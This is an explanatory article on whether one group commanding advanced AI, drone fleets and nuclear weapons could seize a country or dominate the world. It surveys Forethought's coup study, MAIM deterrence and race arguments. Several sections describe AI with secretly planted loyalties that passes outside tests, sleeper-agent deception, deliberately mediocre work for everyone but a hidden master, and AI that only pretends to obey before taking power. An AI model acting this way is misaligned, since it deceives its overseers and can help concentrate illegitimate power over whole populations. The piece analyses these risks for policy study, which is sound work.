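# Control of nuclear arsenals and drone fleets by one group directing advanced AI

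## What it would mean for one group to control AI and armed force

Some researchers and AI executives discuss the possibility that one group directing advanced AI could use control of nuclear arsenals and drone fleets to establish a dictatorship, first over one country and perhaps then over the world. Using armed force has so far required the cooperation of many people. The worry is that machines could replace them, so that whoever commands the machines would need hardly anyone else. Nobody has done this, and the debate is mostly about AI more capable than any that exists.

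"Advanced AI" in this debate means AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for power, such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Forethought, a research organisation, uses roughly that threshold in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), its study of how a few people could use AI to seize a state. The study also assumes that such AI would run as millions of copies or more, think much faster than people, and operate robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers.

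### Who counts as a single controller

A single controller is one person or small group whose orders an advanced AI workforce or armed force obeys and no one else can block. A president whose drones follow her orders is not a single controller if a court, a general or an engineer can ground the drones. Ten officials who can each veto the other nine are not a single controller either, because they check one another. A company executive with no public office could be one if the machines obeyed him and nobody inside or outside the company could stop them.

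Control of AI by one group is different from the existence of a single AI system, though people often confuse the two. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to one chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, KatjaGrace (2014) pointed out that copies of one AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity and still not act as one strategic unit, because different parties might control different copies. If forty armies licensed the same model, for example, each would control its own copy. One person might also command machines that run on software from five suppliers. KatjaGrace also distinguished the people who build an AI from the people who decide what it does. A large staff may build a system that three people control, and a small firm may sell its system to many buyers.

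Control by one group is also different from a lead held by one country. If America is ahead in AI, its presidents, legislators, courts, officers, companies and voters share that lead, and they often block each other. In the discussion under the reading guide, one commenter suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs by attacking Soviet cities before the Soviet Union had bombs of its own. Another commenter doubted it, because the Soviet Union had survived losing so much territory and industry in 1941 and 1942. KatjaGrace found the suggestion plausible for the country, but thought that any small group involved would have struggled to do the same. A country's lead becomes one group's lead only if the group can first get control of the country, or at least of its AI and weapons.

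### How rulers depend on people now

Suppose a head of state orders an armoured brigade into the capital to shut down parliament. This takes staff officers to plan the routes and timings, signallers to pass on the order, mechanics and fuel crews to prepare the vehicles, drivers to take them into the city, and soldiers to turn legislators away. Afterwards, civil servants must still run the ministries and workers must still turn up, or there is little left to rule. Any of these people can stall, leak the plan or refuse, as soldiers sometimes have.

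Forethought observes that even dictators rely on others to maintain their power, because military force needs personnel, government needs officials and an economy needs a workforce. A ruler, elected or not, has to keep persuading, paying or frightening all these people.

This dependence is limited, because a plotter doesn't need the whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters managed to keep other forces from intervening. They needed a small number of people to act and a much larger number to stay in barracks. The effect of AI therefore depends partly on how many of the people who act it could replace, and partly on whether the others would still stay in barracks.

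### Three levels of dominance

"Taking over" can mean at least three things, and they differ enormously in difficulty.

*Taking over one state* means gaining control of its government and armed forces outside its lawful procedures. The few battalions belong at this level.

*Coercing other states* means using threats or force to make foreign governments do something, or stop doing it, while they continue to govern their own people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert positions, gives the example of a country far ahead in AI forcing all other countries to shut down their AI programmes.

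*Governing the world* asks for much more. The ruler has to set taxes and borders everywhere, notice challengers early, and stop them every time.

Being able to destroy a society is not enough to govern it. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than a threat of destruction. A ruler with a few long-range nuclear missiles can threaten a city on another continent, but he can't collect its taxes or find out who there is plotting against him.

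The levels also differ in how much remains outside the ruler's control. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) lists what can limit the damage when a single state goes bad: more successful states overtake it, foreign armies intervene, some of its people emigrate, technology arrives from abroad, and reformers copy better-run societies. These limits all depend on other countries, so a dictator of the whole world would face none of them.

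Forethought argues that very rapid progress in AI might give one country extreme dominance over the rest, and that whoever seized that country would inherit this dominance. It named the United States as the country then at the frontier of AI and China as a possible successor. Someone who seized a country without such dominance would still face the same foreign powers as the previous ruler.

Bostrom also supplied the term *singleton*, which this debate uses for a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and exert effective control over the major features of its domain. His paper on the idea, published in a journal in 2006, grew out of remarks he had published in 2002. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everybody adopted and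 enforced. It may contain many different people pursuing their own aims. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, and that it might then last forever if surveillance and other security technology let it suppress every internal challenge.

Some later writers use "singleton" more narrowly. In *The Singleton Paradox*, an article in a US military journal, Zweibelson (2023) introduces the singleton as a future AI entity that takes over central decision-making for organisations and even societies. This leaves out a human ruler with obedient machines, a case that Bostrom's definition covers and that people have in mind when they worry about a single controller.

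The 2006 paper mentioned an agency with "a decisive lead" in technology, which could use its superiority to keep others from catching up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called this a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. How large an advantage this takes depends on the rivals. The EA Forum entry notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

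A decisive strategic advantage is a capability, so someone could hold it and decline to use it. A singleton is a political arrangement, which states could also create by treaty, merging into a world government without any of them having had the advantage. KatjaGrace's summary of the chapter therefore separates whether a project will get the advantage from whether it will use it to form a singleton. Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI would be more likely than a human group to use the advantage this way.

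### Degrees of weapon autonomy

How many people a ruler needs depends a good deal on how much his weapons do by themselves. The usual reference is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that sorts weapons by what the operator still has to do. Academics and campaigners instead describe weapons by where the human stands in relation to a decision "loop". *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the law and policy journal Just Security, matches the two vocabularies roughly as follows, with remote control added as the simplest case.

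| Arrangement | Pentagon term | Who selects the target | What the human does during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Remotely operated | A person | Steers the weapon and fires it |
| Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous | A person | Approves the target, then may leave tracking and guidance to the machine |
| Human supervision ("on the loop") | Operator-supervised autonomous | The machine | Watches, and can break off the attack |
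| Full autonomy | Autonomous | The machine | Nothing, once the weapon is active |

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons differ in whether a person chooses the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. (The Pentagon counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, since they too can attack without further input.) A semi-autonomous weapon may control nearly everything else, including when to fire, as long as a person has picked the individual target or a "specific target group", which could be one particular formation of tanks but not just any tank.

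In the field, it can be unclear whether a person has chosen the targets. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm, meaning many drones that coordinate with one another under one high-level order, against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that probably belonged to the formation, the Pentagon's definition does not settle whether a person chose those targets.

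A weapon's degree of autonomy can also be an adjustable setting. The American arms company Anduril says its Altius drones can carry out a whole mission while an operator only watches, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, a person still makes the final decision on each attack. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) similarly describe weapons that switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes as the mission requires, and they find labels like "human in the loop" too vague to regulate by. If human approval is required only by policy, a single group in control of the weapons may be able to remove the requirement by changing the policy.

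A single order might be enough to deploy a thousand fully autonomous drones, whereas the same number of remotely piloted drones would need many pilots. Autonomy reduces the number of people needed to carry out an order, but it doesn't determine who has the authority to give one. The Pentagon requires three senior officials to approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve them again before they enter service. A government could go further and require several people to agree before anyone can deploy such a force.

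By late 2026 militaries used AI widely, but no public evidence showed an AI workforce running an army. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for the US Congress, which counted more than 300 Pentagon AI projects. The auditors surveyed officials on ten of them, including tools that pick out targets, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in real operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the projects continuously after deployment. Some weapons already operate with less human involvement. Ukrainian intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. But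 choosing targets is a small part of an army's work, and nobody has publicly shown an AI system that can also handle supply, repairs, planning and command. The Pentagon plans to have an autonomous warfare command by October 2027. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), the plan appears to add autonomous systems to the existing services rather than replace them. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that AI would need capabilities far beyond those of the day to raise the risk of coups notably, but that judgement is eighteen months old and needs rechecking as systems change.

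### Why nuclear weapons protect weaker states

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by ensuring that the attacker would suffer unbearable damage in return. It works even between very unequal states. Suppose a strong state has 3,000 warheads and a weak one has 100. If the strong state destroyed 95 of the weak state's warheads in a surprise first strike, the remaining five could still destroy five cities. The strong state's leader would know this before ordering the strike. Doubling the larger arsenal to 6,000 would change nothing unless it helped destroy those last five warheads.

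A *second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. States protect theirs mainly by hiding the weapons, for instance in submarines at sea or on mobile launchers. A *counterforce strike* is an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used, and it has to work almost perfectly the first time. Surviving weapons are useless unless someone can order their launch, so states also protect their *nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3), which comprises the people, procedures and equipment used to give and carry out nuclear orders.

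An attacker therefore has to find the weapons, cut the chain of command or shoot down whatever still gets launched. Amadori and colleagues write that believers in AI dominance expect capabilities including defences strong enough to undermine mutual destruction and cyberattacks that could completely disable retaliation. If either arrived, a weak state's hundred warheads might no longer protect it.

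Deterrence also protects a state only from other states, and does little to stop a coup by people inside the government that owns the weapons. This weakness does not depend on advances in technology.

### Three views and five disputed points

One view is that a single group with sufficiently advanced AI could seize a country and go on to dominate the world. A second is that rival states and the spread of the technology would prevent this, because no group would stay far enough ahead for long enough. A third is that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, would take control from everyone, including the group that supposedly owned it.

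Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion slightly differently, into doctrines of dominance, extinction and replacement. According to the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much human work without giving anyone overwhelming military power. Someone who expects several states to have militarily overwhelming AI fits the second view above but not the replacement doctrine.

The three views part on five points:

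1. whether one group's technical lead could grow large enough, and last;
2. whether replacing soldiers would remove a real check on the person who commands them;
3. what access to a nuclear arsenal would let a single controller do;
4. what a drone fleet would add, in seizing territory and in holding it;
5. whether people could escape such a ruler by going off the grid, that is, by living without public utilities, phones, bank accounts or other links that leave records.

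## The case that one controller could dominate the world

The view that one group with advanced AI could seize a country and go on to dominate the world rests on five claims, and few of its holders defend all of them:

1. One AI project, or one country, gets far ahead of the rest in advanced AI.
2. AI workers replace the staff on whom rulers, generals and company heads have depended.
3. AI workers also design new weapons, and robots build them quickly.
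4. The few people who direct the AI use it to command a decisive force in one country, and take over its government.
5. They then disarm their rivals abroad, or grow so strong that the rivals can't resist.

The argument also depends on the machines obeying their controller. Forethought points out that a coup could still go ahead if the AI only pretended to obey and later took power for itself.

Five works supply most of the case. Forethought's study, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about seizing a state. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, survey ten problems that would follow if AI did most of the world's research, and concentrated power is one of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote about a race between the United States and China in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational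 Awareness*. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, advise governments on superintelligence, their word for AI vastly better than people at nearly all thinking tasks. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 as a general warning about very powerful AI. They put their effort into different steps:

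| | A lead in AI | Replacing staff | Weapons and production | Taking one country | Outmatching rivals abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Argued | Argued | Argued | Main subject | Briefly |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Argued | Briefly | Argued at length | Briefly | Briefly |
| Aschenbrenner | Argued | Briefly | Argued | No | Main subject |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | As a possibility | Briefly | Briefly | No | As a possibility |
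| Amodei | Assumed | Briefly | Briefly | Briefly | Briefly |

### How the lead would arise

Forethought expects the number of projects developing the most advanced AI to shrink. Training costs are rising beyond what most organisations can pay, and governments may merge projects to keep the technology away from terrorists and rival states. The first project whose AI can do AI research could also get far ahead of the others, because each generation of AI would help build a better one. A project with a large lead might then extend it by buying up chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them.

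Forethought's assumption that such AI would run as millions of copies or more comes from a forecast that the largest AI company will have computers capable of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Nobody knows how much computing a human brain does, so estimates range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between a million copies (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³).

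MacAskill and Moorhouse add a reason a small lead might widen by itself. Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy twice the size of its rival stays twice the size if both grow at the same rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead consider growth whose rate keeps rising. In their example, an economy's size at time *t* is e^(t²), and the leading country is one unit of time ahead on the same curve, so its size is e^((t+1)²). The leader's economy is therefore e^(2t+1) times the size of the follower's, which is about 20 times at *t* = 1 and about 150 times at *t* = 2. They call this a toy example, and the result depends on the curve they chose. The model also leaves out anything the follower might do to close the gap, such as copying the leader's designs.

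### Three ways to get obedient AI

A lead helps a small group only if the group can use the AI for its own ends. Forethought names three conditions that would make this possible.

*Exclusive access* means that only a few people can use the most capable AI. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them to the public. Forethought expects them to keep the most dangerous abilities, such as hacking and weapons design, from the public for far longer and perhaps from most of their own staff, while a chief executive or a president could still demand unrestricted use. Automating research would further reduce the number of people with access, since many researchers can use the best models today only because their work requires it. According to Amodei's later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies by June 2026.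 This is a step towards the automation Forethought has in mind but falls well short of it, since writing code is only part of research.

*Singular loyalty* is an AI system's open obedience to one person or office above law and institutions. Forethought thinks that even a democracy could come to allow this by ordinary steps. A president who is already commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to ask that military AI follow her orders. The alternative is to build weapons that sometimes refuse a commander, and people may not trust a machine to decide which of two authorities is right in a constitutional crisis. If war threatened, officials might deploy the weapons before anyone had settled whom they should obey.

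*Secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve someone other than its apparent owner. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is the head of a leading AI project. He would order the project's AI researchers to give the next generation of AI a hidden loyalty to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successor, and eventually the loyalty would reach systems that the army buys. The army's tests might come too late, because AI inside the project could already have put great effort into preparing the systems to pass them.

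The evidence for secret loyalties is modest so far. Forethought cites experiments in which researchers trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. It concedes that the deception AI could manage in April 2025 was basic and easy to discover, that instilling it took a lot of technical work, and that detection will improve too. But it worries that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they audit, and too little access to the model's internals and training data.

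These conditions reinforce one another. A company head whose AI researchers openly obey him can order them to plant secret loyalties in other AI systems, and outsiders with weaker AI may be unable to find them. A president with exclusive access to a highly capable AI adviser can ask it how to get personally loyal weapons into service, and whether those weapons are loyal enough to support a coup. Secretly loyal AI can also create exclusive access, by doing its best work only for the person it secretly serves and mediocre work for everyone else. It could even give that person's opponents bad advice. A country that guarded only against open loyalty could still end up with a military force that obeys one person.

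### Four routes to an army of machines

Forethought describes four ways in which someone could then gain control of enough armed machines for a coup.

One route to control is a *flawed command structure*, in which the weapons would obey a single official's orders even to carry out a coup. Nobody would need to hack the weapons or hide anything. The official might also use AI advisers to search for a legal argument that the weapons' software would accept, even if human officers would never take it seriously.

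*Secret loyalties* could instead give control to someone outside the chain of command, most likely at the project whose AI designed the weapons. Until the coup, the generals would believe they commanded the force.

*Hacking* requires much better cyber skills than the defenders have, but not a bad command structure or a hidden loyalty. One robot tank isn't enough for a coup, so the attacker must reach a large part of the force at once, disabling some machines and seizing others. If one project's AI designs most military systems in a hurry, it may reuse the same software in many of them, and a few flaws could then open most of the force to attack. Forethought admits that hacking on this scale may still sound implausible.

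The remaining route is a *rapid, secret build-out*, which works even if the state has no military robots to steal. A private army today takes years to assemble and needs many workers, any of whom might reveal the plan. Fully automated design and manufacturing could remove both obstacles. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own staff, grows rich and fills its factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots build an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key officials and patrol the capital. Forethought finds it more plausible that a company would grow openly and then suddenly switch to making weapons than that it would set out to build a secret army from the start.

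Some successful coups have needed far fewer people than a few battalions. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Other forces may stay out because they fear bloodshed, believe the coup is popular or can't tell what is happening until it is over. Control of military AI could also reduce the force needed, since a president who can switch off the machines that might oppose him needs fewer machines to fight for him. A partly automated army might be enough. But both examples come from young states with a recent history of coups. Forethought notes that mature democracies rarely see even an attempt, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect others to do the same. A robot force as small as the one in Dahomey would probably meet much more resistance in Washington.

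AI might also help with a coup in which people do the fighting. In one Forethought scenario, officers hack the AI adviser that most of the army consults. The adviser then tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded, which may be enough to keep other units from intervening.

### The Reeves scenario

Forethought's most detailed scenario combines all three conditions. In 2030 the US government merges frontier AI development into a single programme, Project Prometheus, and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to lead it. Once the project has AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his human research teams with AI systems that answer only to him. This gives him singular loyalty inside the project, where nobody can object to what he asks for next.

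As superintelligence approaches, Reeves begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn it into a weapon. He consults an AI adviser that only he can use, and it suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. His AI workforce builds in this loyalty, and each generation of systems passes it to the next. Outside organisations test the systems rigorously and find nothing, because the project's capabilities far exceed everyone else's. The US military then deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that all secretly serve Reeves. When the President tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state, and the generals can't override the machines.

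The story proves nothing by itself, but it illustrates what has to go wrong. The government has to put all frontier development under one man and let him dismiss the people who could have watched him. Outside testers have to lack AI good enough to find the hidden loyalty. The military has to rely on one project for its drones, tanks and the networks that connect them. If half the tanks had run on a competitor's software, Reeves might have faced an opposing force instead of helpless generals. Forethought proposes remedies for these weak points, such as having several independent AI projects supply the military.

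Reeves also starts with moderate aims. He wants to keep a dangerous technology away from people he distrusts, and only later takes over the country. Forethought considers this the most plausible way for someone to begin, so screening out people who openly want to be dictators would not be enough.

The story leaves out the foreign power after Reeves takes over. But world domination would depend on whether that power accepted his rule, attacked or built a Reeves of its own.

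### From one country to the world

Forethought covers the rest of the world in a short paragraph and a footnote. The footnote lists four ways a major power with superintelligence might dominate the others: stopping them from developing powerful AI, inventing weapons that change the military balance at least as much as nuclear weapons did, sustaining faster economic growth, or seizing solar energy in space. Forethought also concedes that foreign powers could prevent plotters who held only one state from making their rule permanent.

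Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but nuclear deterrence would still work. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance and could decide its rivals' fate. Advanced drones, or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure, would provide only subnuclear dominance. A strategic monopoly would require more, such as sensors that reveal submarines or missile defences that stop any retaliation.

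Subnuclear dominance could be enough to coerce nuclear-armed states, but a controller who wanted to govern them against their will would probably need a strategic monopoly. Suppose country A could shut down country B's power grid in an afternoon. B might give way in a dispute over trade or a border, but if B still had nuclear missiles hidden at sea, A could not safely send an army to replace B's government.

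Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would bring that monopoly. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance", a lead of only months might be decisive if progress were fast enough, and the leader could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used. His main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had a technical lead of 20 to 30 years and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner reasons that if AI compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could give as large an advantage as the coalition had.

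The 1991 Gulf War shows that better technology can win a battle quickly, but not that it can overcome nuclear deterrence, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition also didn't try to govern Iraq. The United States did occupy the country in 2003, and after again winning the opening campaign within weeks, it fought an insurgency for years. Aschenbrenner also cites an Iranian attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent. At that rate, about three warheads would get through in a nuclear attack of the same size.

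He expects future weapons to be far better than any of this, with thousands of interceptors for each missile and hidden swarms of tiny drones sabotaging launchers. He grants that nobody knows the limits of science or the "many frictions that could slow things down". He also warns that weak security at American laboratories would let China steal the key algorithms and catch up, in which case the lead his argument depends on might never appear.

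One group might also come to dominate the world without a war. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that whoever gets ahead could buy up rare minerals, chip materials and the best sites for power generation before others saw their value. The leader could also place solar farms on the high seas or in space, where ownership is legally unclear, and file an unprecedented number of patents. Each move might be lawful, or at least hard to challenge. If one country or coalition became much more powerful than the rest of the world combined, it could in practice become the world's government. This path avoids a first strike, but it is slower and more visible than a coup, so rivals would have time to object.

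### Four tools of one regime

Amodei most directly links repression at home to dominance abroad. Autocrats are limited by the reluctance of the people who enforce their orders, and he expects AI to remove that limit. If one country's military controlled the most powerful AI and other countries had nothing equivalent, he writes, the contest would resemble "a war between humans and mice". He concludes that domestic repression and military dominance together could produce a global totalitarian dictatorship.

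Amodei lists four tools that worry him most:

- armed drones in their millions or billions, able to defeat any army and to follow every citizen;
- surveillance that breaks into computers everywhere and makes sense of everything people write or say;
- propaganda from AI companions that get to know a person over years and shape his opinions;
- strategic advice from what he calls a "virtual Bismarck", which could improve the other three and probably find new ones.

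AI surveillance, AI companions, drones and an AI strategic adviser could cover for one another's weaknesses. If a province resented a new tax, surveillance could detect the anger in private conversations before anyone organised a protest. Companions might persuade most people to accept the tax, drones could follow the few who stayed defiant, and the adviser would tell the ruler when to threaten and when to lower the tax. The same drones could hold off a foreign army that came to help the province. Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10 million drone* (2026) reported that Amodei spoke in March 2026 of a single leader who might command ten million drones.

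The strength of the evidence varies by tool. China already uses AI in surveillance, including against the Uyghurs, so wider AI surveillance would extend an existing practice. Drones are already central to the war in Ukraine, but Amodei notes that they are not yet fully autonomous and are a tiny fraction of what might be possible. The claim about propaganda has much less support. Amodei infers from reports of "AI psychosis" and of people with AI girlfriends that far stronger models could essentially brainwash "many (most?) people". These cases suggest that AI can strongly affect some users, but they don't show that it could control the opinions of a nation.

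Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies that are strong in AI, then about other undemocratic countries with large data centres. He puts AI companies last because he thinks they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and admits that the subject is awkward for him because he runs one. Forethought gives company leaders a larger role, because they could plant secret loyalties in an AI system before any government received it. The disagreement affects where to look for threats, since a secret loyalty could be hidden inside a country's own army, while a rival government's forces are visible from outside.

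Amodei also thinks there is little time. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he expects AI with Nobel-level ability across many fields within a year or two, though he says progress may not continue at its present pace. In his June essay, he warned that such rapid progress, combined with the power that intelligence confers, could allow a "surprise seizure of power". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he still thinks democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

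### Where the argument is thinnest

The sources offer the least argument for the step from controlling one country to dominating the whole world. Forethought refers readers to Hendrycks and colleagues and to a paper that was still unpublished in 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues list superweapons that might exist one day but don't estimate how likely any of them is, and they argue that rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance before it succeeded. Amodei assumes that other countries lack equivalent AI. Of these sources, only Aschenbrenner argues for the step at length, but he relies on comparisons with wars in which the losing side had no nuclear weapons.

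Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks et al. also write about states, but a single controller needs a lead over his own country and the rest of the world at the same time. In Forethought's scenario, the plotter gains the lead over the world by seizing a country that already has it. If he seized the country before it had that lead, he would have to overtake foreign powers that had just watched the coup, while keeping the country running.

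A very large lead in AI would make a hidden loyalty in AI systems harder to detect, speed up the development of new weapons, and leave foreign governments less time to respond. With a small lead, nearly every step becomes doubtful. The argument that one controller could dominate the world therefore depends much more on the size of the lead than the argument that one could stage a coup at home, because a coup may require only a few hundred machines and confusion among some generals.

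Rivals might attack before they knew how large the lead was. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and the Soviet Union and China went on to build large arsenals.

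## The case that rival states and the spread of AI would prevent it

Many people who take advanced AI seriously doubt that one group could use it to dominate the world. They make three independent arguments. The first is that rival states would wreck the leading AI project before it became unstoppable. The second is that a government that thought the race through would see that winning, like losing, might ruin it. The third is that AI would spread to other countries while armies and ministries took years to make use of it, so a lead in developing AI would seldom become lasting power.

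### Sabotage before the lead is decisive

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to stop any rival that tries for a strategic monopoly. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Suppose China learns that an American project is a year away from superintelligence. If the Americans keep control of it, China will be at their mercy, and if they lose control of it, everyone may be in danger. Either prospect gives China a reason to disable the project while it still can. The United States would have the same reason if China were ahead.

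Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly drastic measures:

1. *Espionage.* Intelligence agencies find out how far the project has got and what they would need to attack.
2. *Covert sabotage.* Blackmailed or planted insiders tamper with the training data or the model, or hackers degrade the training so that the finished AI disappoints its makers. The model for this is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.
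3. *Open cyberattack.* Hackers disable a data centre's cooling or the power plants that supply it, and accept that the victim will notice.
4. *Physical strikes.* Missiles or bombs destroy the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think states would probably not need to go this far.
5. *Wider hostilities.* The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The project's owner would struggle to protect it. Burying a very large data centre would add years to construction and greatly increase the cost, and it wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal employees. A government may therefore never bid for dominance if it expects rivals to ruin the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to strengthen this deterrent by making the escalation ladder explicit, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

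Critics reply that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because no training run is as unmistakable as a nuclear attack, which Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* describes as a clear red line. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a red line for AI might be training a model that reaches some advanced level of hacking ability. But rivals would have to detect that a model had reached that level, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's inventors admit. A satellite photograph of a data centre won't show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a model to design weapons.

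Security creates a further difficulty because, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the leading projects would need enough of it to keep their models from terrorists and criminals, but not so much that rival states could no longer spy on and sabotage them. It is hard to see who would deliberately maintain that level of security. A sabotaged training run can also be restarted, and *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress rather than delay it.

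Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM deters only if the important decision-makers already accept it, and that there is always "someone who doesn't get the word". They expect MAIM to be temporary anyway, because better hardware and algorithms will keep changing what a dangerous project needs. A project that fits into a few ordinary buildings would be much harder to find and hit than one that needs its own power station.

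Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered the critics by restating the basic claim that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. This seems right, and governments may well attempt sabotage whether or not anyone has agreed on red lines. But vague red lines make sabotage more dangerous without making it more likely to work, so MAIM gives better grounds for expecting a crisis than for expecting the leader to fail.

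It offers even less protection against a coup at home. In Forethought's fictional scenario, where Reeves ran Project Prometheus, Chinese spies inside the programme would have reported an American government project but might never have learned that one man controlled it. Even if they had, Beijing might not have risked a war over a ruler who threatened only his own citizens.

### A race that its winner might regret

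People who want the United States to race for superintelligence assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) doesn't defend either assumption, but argues that anyone who accepts both should be afraid to race.

The military advantage would require AI to improve in a sudden leap and to undermine nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, other states would see that they were losing in time to spy or attack, and the technology would spread across borders while they caught up. But a project that really might end China's nuclear deterrent gives China a strong reason to attack before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war:

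- Rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean. But then they aren't racing, and there is no race to win.
- The project stays secret. This is unlikely, given the construction, the electricity, the supply chains and the number of researchers.
- Rivals think they might win themselves. But then the race is so close that nobody can spare time for safety.

If rivals can steal the leading group's AI work, they keep pace, and if they can't, they have more reason to bomb the project. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the countries in second place regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

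A country that avoided war could still lose control of its AI, and the rapid advance that gave it a military advantage would also leave it the least time to learn how to control the AI. Even if the AI remained obedient, the few people in charge of a system that could defeat foreign armies would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a coup would become far more likely. Forethought raises the same concern, but starts its analysis with someone plotting a coup rather than with the race between states.

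If all this is so, states should prefer mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman model their choice as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, two states get 10 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by matching what it expects the other to do, whether that is holding back (10 points rather than 2) or racing (1 rather than 0).

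With these numbers, a state does better by holding back if it thinks the probability *p* that its rival will hold back is greater than 1/9, about 11 per cent. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could support an agreement even if they were far from perfect.

The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 12, a state would do best to race whatever its rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman put the value low because the winner faces war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. But a person who wants to rule alone would see the end of democracy as a benefit. The argument should therefore worry a parliament more than a would-be dictator who already controls the project.

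Fear could also start a race between governments that understand the danger. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, American officials think they would have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they built it. If they held back, they think there is a 20 per cent chance that China would build it, an outcome they consider equally bad. They decide to build it because 10 per cent is the smaller risk.

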